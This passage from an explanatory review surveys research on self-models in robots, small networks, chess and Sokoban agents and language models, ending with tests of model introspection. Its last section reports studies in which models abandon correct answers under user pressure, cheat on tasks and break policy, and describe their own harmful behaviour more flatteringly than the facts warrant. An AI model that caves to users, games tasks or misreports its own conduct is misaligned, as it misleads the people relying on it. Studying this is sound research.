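| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, recovery took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The map was small enough to search because it allowed only five values for each of the six legs, or $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. A standard search over the 36 parameters of each gait found no working gait.

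This is good evidence that a robot can recover from damage without a model of its damaged body. However, engineers had computed the map from a simulation of the robot, just as they could compute the delivery robot's battery table from a model of its motors. The map is also more than a lookup table, because one trial changes the predictions for many gaits. These predictions are a model of the robot's abilities, so the robot still used a kind of self-model to recover.

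### Learning a body model from images

Lipson's group later replaced the simulated limbs with neural networks that learn from cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a network that takes a point in space and the robot's joint angles, and outputs the distance from that point to the robot's surface. Before the robot moves, a planner can use the network to check whether a posture would cause a collision.

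In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), Hu, Lin and Lipson modeled an arm with four joints using only one ordinary camera, whereas an earlier method used five depth cameras. They also compared the self-model with a lookup table. For each of 2,000 new postures, the table returned the stored image whose joint angles were closest to those of the new posture, while the self-model predicted a new image. The self-model had lower errors for both of the arms they tested.

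The self-model also took less space, at 333 kilobytes, than the 8,000 training images, which would take about 10 megabytes at one bit per pixel before compression. A finer table would quickly become impractical. If each joint can turn through 180 degrees, storing an image for every 9 degrees takes $21^4$, or about 194,000, images, and storing one for every degree takes about a billion.

This is unusually direct evidence that a compact self-model can outperform stored examples, but it concerns only the accuracy of predicted images. The arm also used its self-model to follow a spiral and avoid obstacles, but no system without a self-model attempted those tasks for comparison.

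In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), Hu, Chen and Lipson tested a self-model on walking. A robot with a camera on its body predicted how each of 100 possible commands would change its position and orientation, then carried out the best one. They also tested the method on a simulated humanoid. One comparison system predicted the results of its commands without images, and another used a gait generator without predictions.

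| Intended direction | Mean distance, self-model with images | Mean distance, self-model without images | Mean distance, gait generator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.27 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Right | 2.01 | −0.70 | 0.35 |
| Left | 1.67 | 1.53 | 0.41 |

The self-model with images did best in every direction. The self-model without images did slightly worse than the gait generator at moving forward, and the robot using it moved the wrong way when it was supposed to move to the right. A poor self-model can therefore be worse than none, although the gait generator's results varied widely.

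When the researchers fitted the real walking robot with a broken leg, it veered to the right. It then moved at random for about 30 minutes, used the data to retrain its self-model, and could walk forward again.

| Method | What changes after damage | Data from the damaged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot of 2006 | Estimated sizes of the limbs | 16 movements |
| Koos and colleagues | Estimates of where the old body model fails | 25 tests |
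| Cully and colleagues | Predicted speeds of stored gaits | About 8 trials |
| Visual self-model for walking | The whole self-model | 7,000 steps |

The robots and the damage differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. Still, nothing in them suggests that an explicit body model makes recovery faster. The better argument for a body model is that an agent can reuse it. Hu and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who takes up badminton and has to learn new rules but not how to run. The map of gaits predicts only forward speed, so designers would need to build another map for turning. A retrained body model could be used to choose commands for either task, although the damaged robot was tested only on walking forward.

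### Newer body models

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, points out that both of these camera-based methods assume the robot already knows which body in view is its own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) removes this assumption. A humanoid robot sees several bodies and picks out the one whose movements match the readings from its own joints. This gives the robot a simple form of self-locating knowledge. The robot then uses images of that body to learn a three-dimensional self-model. The model covers only the body's geometry, so it can predict where an arm will be but not whether the arm can lift a box.

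Visual self-models also have to work outside a tidy laboratory. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that the single-camera method relied on clean outlines of the robot against a white background, and adds steps to remove noise and separate the robot from clutter.

A model that predicts images well may still get the joints wrong. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, therefore have their model learn the position and direction of each joint's axis explicitly, using measured positions of the end of the arm as well as images. On a real arm with six joints, their model's predictions of where the arm's end would be were typically off by 6.4 mm (the median). The standard model was off by 11.7 mm, even after calibration. This shows that a robot can learn a better body model than the one its engineers supplied. Since both systems had a body model, the comparison doesn't show how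 well the arm would work without one.

### Networks that predict their own activity

A network can also learn to model its own processing. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave classifiers the extra task of predicting the activity of some of their own neurons. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\lVert \hat a - a\rVert^2,$$

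where $L_c$ is the classification error, $a$ is the actual activity of $n$ neurons, and $\hat a$ is the network's prediction of it. The weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of the two tasks.

The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. Premakumar and colleagues removed the extra outputs and then measured complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the final layer, which is narrower when more weights are close to zero. The second was the real log canonical threshold, which they interpret as the number of dimensions the network effectively uses. Both measures fell with self-prediction in all three tasks, and the second generally fell further as $w_s$ increased.

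Accuracy on new examples barely changed. It was the same or slightly lower for digits and photographs, and slightly higher for film reviews. The smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task when $w_s$ was 20 or 50. If simpler networks generalise better, accuracy should have risen more clearly, but these tasks may have been too easy to show it.

Premakumar and colleagues explain the result by noting that $a$, like $\hat a$, depends on the network's weights. Training can therefore reduce the error by improving the prediction or by making the neurons' activity easier to predict, and they argue that it does the latter. This is plausible, but they compared the self-modeling networks only with networks that had no extra task. A different extra task, or an ordinary penalty on complexity, might have simplified the networks just as much.

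The self-model in this experiment is also very limited. In the digit networks, the output layer receives the same activity it has to predict, so it could get a perfect score by copying its input. Copying wouldn't help the network predict which digits it will misread.

### A model of attention

Attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano helped develop, proposes that the brain controls its attention with a simplified model of that attention, called an attention schema. Conant and Ashby's work on regulators partly inspired the theory. Since their theorem doesn't show that every good controller needs a model, the claim about attention has to be tested separately.

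Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested the theory with a simple game. A ball falls through a 10-by-10-pixel grid, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle. Random noise fills the grid except inside a movable 3-by-3-pixel window, which represents the agent's attention. At each of ten steps, the agent gains half a point if the ball is inside the window and loses half a point if it isn't. It gains two points for a catch and loses two for a miss. The attention schema is a second grid that shows where the window is.

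After 150,000 training games, agents with the schema scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, which means they kept the ball in the window for about 8.5 of the ten steps. Agents trained without it scored about 0.4, or 5.4 steps. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers switched off the schema in agents that had trained with it.

The agents without the schema could in principle have worked out where the window was, because it appeared as a clear patch in the noise. The schema therefore made information about the agent's own state easier to use. But the researchers supplied the schema, and it was perfectly accurate, much as a battery gauge gives a robot a reading of its charge. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might manage without the schema.

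An attention schema may also help agents deal with each other, a benefit that solo tasks would miss. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that an attention schema made networks better at judging and cooperating with other networks, and that greater complexity in general did not explain the gain. One interpretation is that learning to predict its own attention also helps a network predict another's.

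### An attention schema that the agent learned

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent would develop a schema on its own. They used a similar game but replaced the second grid's automatic display with a black square that the agent could move separately from its window. The agent earned points only for tracking and catching the ball, so it got no direct reward for making the square follow the window.

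The table converts the average scores into steps and catches, for games in which each pixel outside the window had a 50 per cent chance of being black.

| Agent | Steps with the ball in the window, out of 8 | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move the square as it liked | 7.7 | 93% |
| Square always copied the window | 7.7 | 94% |
| Trained with a free square, then its moves randomised | 4.9 | 49% |
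| Trained with a free square, then the square removed | 3.2 | 28% |
| Trained without the square | 3.6 | 29% |

The agent had learned to use the square to track its attention. A separate network given only the square could identify the window's exact location 61 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when the square moved at random. The network was right 60 per cent of the time when given only the game grid, and 81 per cent when given both the grid and the square. The square often didn't match the window exactly, but the agent did as well as one with a perfect copy. A partial self-model was enough because the grid supplied some of the missing information.

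This is the strongest evidence from these experiments that a self-model can develop because it improves performance. It also fits the no-aliasing theorem, since the agent had to track a fact about itself that it couldn't fully determine from its current observation. But the researchers made this solution easy to find. The square was the same size as the window, started in the same place and could make the same three moves. The agent had no other memory, so the square was its only way to carry information from one step to the next. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a larger network or one with memory might find the window without this help.

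The schema was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the agent could easily see where the window was, and randomising the square's moves barely affected its score. Even then, the square's position carried information about the window, so the agent had developed a self-model that it hardly needed.

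## Stored patterns, heuristics and planning inside trained networks

In most of the experiments on robots and small networks, researchers supplied the self-model or made it easy to learn. Developers train large networks only to predict text or win games, usually without designing any part as a model of the world or of the network itself. Many of these networks already perform well, so their inner workings are evidence of how far a system can get on stored patterns and narrow rules.

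### Two lookup-table accounts of language models

In an unfinished draft, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, Tom Cunningham (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Models learn from far more data than any person does but generalise less well from it, so the rarity of a task should predict failure better for models than for people. For example, if the rules of chess were changed slightly to make "chmess", a typical person might play a little worse, while a typical model would play far worse because so much of its skill comes from imitation.

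Under the theory, models can also do rare tasks that split into common ones. Hardly anyone asks for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but a model can answer each half separately. Cunningham suggests that this is why models fail more often at tasks that take people longer. If each part has a 95 per cent chance of being familiar, every part will be familiar in 60 per cent of ten-part tasks but only 8 per cent of fifty-part tasks. However, a model that made random errors on one part in twenty would succeed at the same rates, so the pattern is weak evidence for the theory.

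In a second account of how models work inside, a language model is a giant lookup table whose entries are small circuits rather than finished answers, which would make the table too large to exist. Each circuit does a short calculation, and other circuits can use its output. The circuits share neurons, which lets the network hold an enormous number of them, and a quick parallel step selects the ones that suit the current text.

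The main limit on such a system is the number of steps it can do in sequence. Adding 12,288 numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, does roughly five sums of that size, one after another, in each of its 96 layers. This comes to about 6,700 rounds per token, however hard the question is.

One account can be true of a model when the other is not. A model could contain compact algorithms that work only on inputs like its training data, which would fit Cunningham's theory but not the circuit account. A model made of shallow circuits might also combine them in ways that work on very unfamiliar tasks.

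### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Some of the best evidence for the circuit account comes from simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models neither used a general procedure, like the column method that children learn, nor recalled memorised answers.

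The researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers for a given operation. About 91 per cent of these 3,200 neurons followed a rule the researchers could identify. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

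Rules like this can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three. A complete table of additions of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000 would have about 500,000 rows, far more than the 3,200 rules.

Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on prompts covered by that rule, and by less on other prompts. It fell much further when they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

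This system is fully shallow, and it gets most of the sums it covers right. It also fails in a way that the column method would not. When Llama3-8B got a sum wrong, many rules still applied, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than usual. The result may not hold for every model, because these four read a number such as 226 as a single unit. The column method needs separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn the method.

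### The same picture from two different networks

A network trained by gradient descent could store a fact once and use it everywhere, or store a separate copy for each use. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a clear case of separate copies when they compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do.

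Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first one's picture, then varied individual weights in both. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changes the height of the mouth, and most changes keep the face symmetrical. In the second network, changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways and almost always breaks the symmetry. The two sides of its skull match only in the final layer.

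Kumar and colleagues call the second network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network store what could be a single fact, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The delivery robot that stores its energy consumption in 1,000 separate copies is fractured in the same way.

The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent always has this effect. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, whereas the second network was trained directly on a single finished picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on a huge number of skulls might learn to store their symmetry only once.

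Counting errors give indirect evidence about how language models work. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three trials, which suggests that it had more than one way of counting. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. It may have a single method of counting, or separate methods that cover more cases.

### Chess without search

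Chess programs usually choose a move by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, rate every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion ratings. A network with 270 million parameters then learned to predict the ratings. During a game it rates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest rating.

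The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have relied on stored positions.

This result is impressive for a system with no explicit search, but the network's training data came from Stockfish's searches, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. An agent-like process was therefore part of the network's history, as in Garrabrant's conjecture about giant tables. The network might also do some searching internally. In a test of smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with two or four layers solved at most about half of the puzzles, while those with eight or more solved about 80 per cent.

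Explicit search still makes a large difference. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the network earned an Elo rating of 2299. Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, was rated 2292 when it used only the network that proposes its moves, and 2858 when it also searched. A gap of 566 Elo means the version with search would win about 96 per cent of the available points against the version without it.

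The 270-million-parameter network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, partly because it had no record of its earlier moves. If two plans both led to checkmate, it could keep switching between them until it made a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by having Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 per cent.

An agent that could predict its own later moves would avoid this problem, because it could tell which plan it would complete. However, the training data rated every forced checkmate at 100 per cent, so the network never learned to prefer a win in three moves to a win in five. Ratings that favoured faster wins might have solved most of the problem without a self-model.

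### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela, without the engine's external search. The network has a separate internal representation for each square of the board. The researchers chose about 22,500 hard puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each solution included at least the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

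In one experiment, researchers replaced the network's activity for a single square with its activity for that square in a slightly different position. The effect was unusually large for the square where the third move would land. In layer 10, it was enough on average to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square where the first move lands and the one researchers had altered to create the different position, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

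The researchers also removed a single number that controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Removing all 4,095 other numbers in the same part of the network did much less damage. A probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

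Rules about the current arrangement of pieces can't easily explain these results, so the network probably looks ahead in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in ordinary positions, where simple rules may be enough.

The network may look ahead successfully and still not play the move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek's *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice in a middle layer but not in its final output. These puzzles showed signs of look-ahead similar to those in the puzzles it solved. In 87 per cent of them the correct line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead.

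The later layers gave more weight to safety. When the researchers changed the activity in one layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. On a general set of puzzles, the change raised its success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although it also caused some new mistakes. The network therefore contains both look-ahead and general preferences about style of play, which sometimes wrongly override the look-ahead.

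### A Sokoban agent that predicts its own moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards alone. "Model-free" means its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what its actions would do.

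The researchers fitted probes to the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes that received only the current board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

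To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route. They changed the agent's internal activity to indicate that it would never use the short route and would start along the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after changes based on random probes.

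| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| The agent's own path, random probes | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| The path of a box | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| The path of a box, random probes | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a similar network plans. Some groups of neurons store the planned moves, with one neuron in each group for each square. The connections between them extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so another route can develop.

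When the researchers erased what 37 of these groups had stored from the previous step, the agent solved about 41 per cent fewer levels. Doing the same to 37 other groups reduced its success by about 11 per cent. When the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the agent could solve a level on a 40-by-40 grid, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids.

These connections encode how each move changes a position, and they work the same way all over the board, so they are part of a compact, shared world model that the agent learned from reward alone. The agent also models its own future behaviour, because it contains predictions of its own moves, and changing those predictions changes what it does. This meets the demanding standard much more clearly than a pattern that only a probe can find.

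This self-model is narrow, however. Because the agent follows its own predictions, their accuracy doesn't show that it could predict a habit or flaw that interfered with its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found no estimate by the agent of its own skill at Sokoban, and such an estimate would have been of little use to it.

The network's design also made this kind of planning easier to learn, because the network applies the same connections at every square and runs through its layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design, but leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

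### Intermediate steps in language models

Language models can also work through intermediate steps that they don't write down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have used a stored link from Dallas to Austin or identified the state first.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. As the model answered Austin, internal features representing Texas were active. Suppressing these and activating the features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which shows that the model used the state to find the capital. The paper also reports signs of a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both methods at once.

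In another experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it started the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" made the model more likely to end the line with "green". The intervention worked only at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

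The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it relied on a simplified copy of the model. They therefore present these cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

Later work suggests that models vary considerably. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. Probes could recover information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more reliably in larger models. But when the researchers replaced the activity there, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhymes substantially. The other models kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line and hardly used the information at the line break.

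*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes larger models that plan little when they start the second line of a couplet. They use the rhyme only when features that mark the approaching end of the line become active. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some evidence of planning, though weaker, even in the smallest models it tested. A model can therefore write good rhymes by planning ahead or by leaving the rhyme until the end of the line.

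### New games and an open problem

Nearly all of these networks are weaker than current models. Recent results are a better test of Cunningham's theory, because they involve tasks that should have had few close matches in the training data. One such task is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules, the goal and what their controls do.

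In "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Cunningham's theory would predict this result. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard test setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

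The low scores in March therefore didn't reflect a lasting limit on language models. The scores may have risen because the newer models generalise better, or because their developers trained them on many similar games once the format was known. The second explanation is consistent with Cunningham's theory, and the scores alone can't rule it out.

AI systems have also solved open mathematical problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Fast methods exist for finding the determinant of a large grid, but the proofs show that the number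 of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

The models can't have found these proofs by retrieving stored answers, because no proof existed yet. But Cunningham's theory requires only similar tasks, and mathematicians have published many proofs about how hard calculations are. The theory also allows for rare tasks that split into common ones. Every formal proof splits into small steps that follow familiar rules, so on a generous reading, the theory allows a model to prove any theorem that has a proof.

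The hard part is choosing the steps. A 100-step proof with ten plausible options at each step has $10^{100}$ possible sequences. Something has to guide the model to a sequence that works, just as something had to pick out Yudkowsky's giant table from all the useless ones, but the theory doesn't explain what guides the model.

Cunningham's theory is false if "similar" means that the training data must contain nearly the same problem. If it means only that the parts must be familiar, the theory rules out very little. To make it testable, researchers would need to measure how similar a task is to the training data before they see whether a model succeeds. For example, they could invent many versions of chmess, a variant of chess, after a model was trained and check how quickly its play got worse as the rules differed more from those of chess.

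These results are also weak evidence about self-models. A theorem's truth doesn't depend on who proves it, so a prover could in principle work without any facts about itself. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant because players have to learn what their controls do. But a high score doesn't show whether a model represents its controls compactly or uses a separate rule for each situation.

### Shallow parts in long chains

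Supporters of the circuit account can reply that a system can carry out deep reasoning by using enough shallow parts in sequence. Column addition is an example. A table with 200 rows can list the result for every pair of digits, with and without a carry. Someone who applies it column by column can add numbers of any length, whereas a single table for adding two 20-digit numbers would need $10^{40}$ rows.

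Language models can work in a similar way by writing out their reasoning. Each new token gives a model the size of GPT-3 about 6,700 more rounds of calculation, so 10,000 tokens allow about 67 million. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits if there are 100,000 to choose from, but the model can reread everything it has written, and its later layers can also use the results of earlier layers from previous tokens.

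This reply convincingly defends shallow parts, but it doesn't show that the whole system is shallow. Every column of the sum uses the same 200 rows, so the person with the table follows a compact general method. Similarly, a language model might use only narrow rules to produce each token and still follow a general method over thousands of tokens. Evidence from single-step arithmetic can't rule this out.

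A long chain of reasoning also needs a record of its progress. Someone adding columns has to keep track of the carry and the current column. A model that tries several approaches to a proof will repeat failed ones unless it can tell which it has already tried. This record is information about the system's past behaviour, so it counts as a minimal self-model, even if it exists only in the text the model has written. It doesn't have to include an estimate of the model's abilities. Such an estimate would help the model decide which approach to try next or when to give up, but a fixed rule such as "move on after three failures" might be enough for many problems.

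## What language models know about themselves: behavioural tests

Researchers can ask a language model about itself and check its answers against its behaviour, which they can't do with a chess network. But an accurate answer may not come from self-knowledge. A model that says it gives in when users object may be right only because most AI assistants do. Stricter tests therefore look for privileged access, by checking whether the model describes itself more accurately than an outsider with the same evidence about it.

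An agent can have a useful self-model without privileged access. The delivery robot can learn how often it fails on ice from a log that anyone could read. A language model that predicts its own behaviour no better than an outsider might still know enough about itself to make better decisions, so the accuracy of its self-descriptions matters as well as their origin.

### Predicting one's own answers

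In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, without giving the answer. For example, a model might continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". If asked for the second character of its continuation, it should say "u". The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrow task) with 30,000 examples of such questions about its own answers. They also fine-tuned a second model on the first model's answers, then tested both on new sets of prompts.

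| Model whose answers they had to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

General ability can't explain this result, because each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. More data wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's answers hardly improved after 10,000 examples.

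Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to imitate another model's answers, which also changed its answers to prompts outside that training. Although it had no further training in predicting its own answers, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent.

The researchers suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by self-simulation, computing the answer internally as it normally would and then picking out the relevant property. This would explain why the models failed with longer answers. They did no better than guessing the most common response when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change an answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5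 per cent.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that self-simulation would involve privileged access but argues that it needs no representation of the model's own processing. Self-simulation would also do little for performance, because an agent that has already computed its answer can usually just give it.

### Predictions without special training

Before fine-tuning, the models in Binder and colleagues' experiment did about as well as always guessing the most common response would. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without this fine-tuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, and the models must make their predictions without reasoning in writing first.

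| Task | Range of scores across ten models |
|---|---|
| Predict a particular word of one's answer, such as the third | 38–60% |
| Predict one's choice in an ethical dilemma after step-by-step reasoning | 54–70% |
| Identify which wording of a question produced one's answer | 36–61% |
| Write clues from which a fresh copy can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). A model that did well on one task often did not do well on another, and the clue game was too easy to show differences between models. The comparison also did not account for how similar the models were, and a similar model should be a better predictor.

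The dilemma task gave a striking result for GPT-5.2. The researchers compared three sets of probabilities for its two options: its choice after reasoning, its prediction of that choice, and its immediate choice. They measured the distance between two distributions as

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the model chooses option A 80 per cent of the time after reasoning. If it chooses A half the time when answering immediately, the distance from its reasoned choices is 0.19. If it predicts a 70 per cent chance that it will choose A after reasoning, the distance is 0.03. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

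Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to what it will decide later. A simpler possibility is that asking the model to predict the outcome of careful reasoning leads it to weigh the dilemma more carefully. It could then predict its later choice more accurately without any information about its own habits.

### Do similar models predict each other as well?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did control for similarity between models. They measured a model's knowledge of grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigned to a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical one, and by asking it questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical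 model, such as the same model trained from a different random start.

The study covered 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models' answers correlated only weakly with their probabilities, at no more than 0.25 even when both came from the same model. One model's answers matched another's probabilities better when the two models were similar, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this trend would predict. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result, as did an analysis of only the largest models.

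This result is good evidence that the models don't use their own probabilities when they answer questions about language. It is weaker evidence about how a model would answer questions about its own behaviour, because the test questions were about English. A model that has learned a grammatical rule can answer them by applying the rule, without reporting on itself.

Song and colleagues suspect that Binder and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage partly because Llama and GPT-4o differ so much. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests an explanation that fits both results. On this account, models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can draw on the concepts they have learned, which doesn't require them to monitor their own processing.

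### Is the description about this model?

A claim such as "I would not lie under pressure" is much broader than a prediction about one short answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such broad claims on six smaller models and three frontier models, running the frontier models with and without reasoning. Their nine evaluations covered behaviours including giving in to users, cheating on tasks and breaking company policy.

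One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each exam subject. The model then had to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and actual rates would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they had no such relation.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
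|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, from its record in other cases | 0.19 |
| A different model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
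| Average of other models' answers about themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

When the models saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves correlated only slightly better with their own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25). Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

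After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the average behaviour of other models, predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what the model did. Some of that correlation could come from self-knowledge, but a better reading of the questions could also produce it. In the tests with long tasks, the models saw only the opening situation, so they may have failed to foresee how the task would develop.

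These models seem to apply a general picture of AI systems to themselves, mostly without adjusting it to fit their own behaviour. Adjusting it would have helped on some of the evaluations, because the models differed considerably in which situations led them to misbehave.

Other studies disagree about privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped observers predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changing a prompt would alter an answer, and found that each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its text is, but a different model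 that read the same text did just as well.

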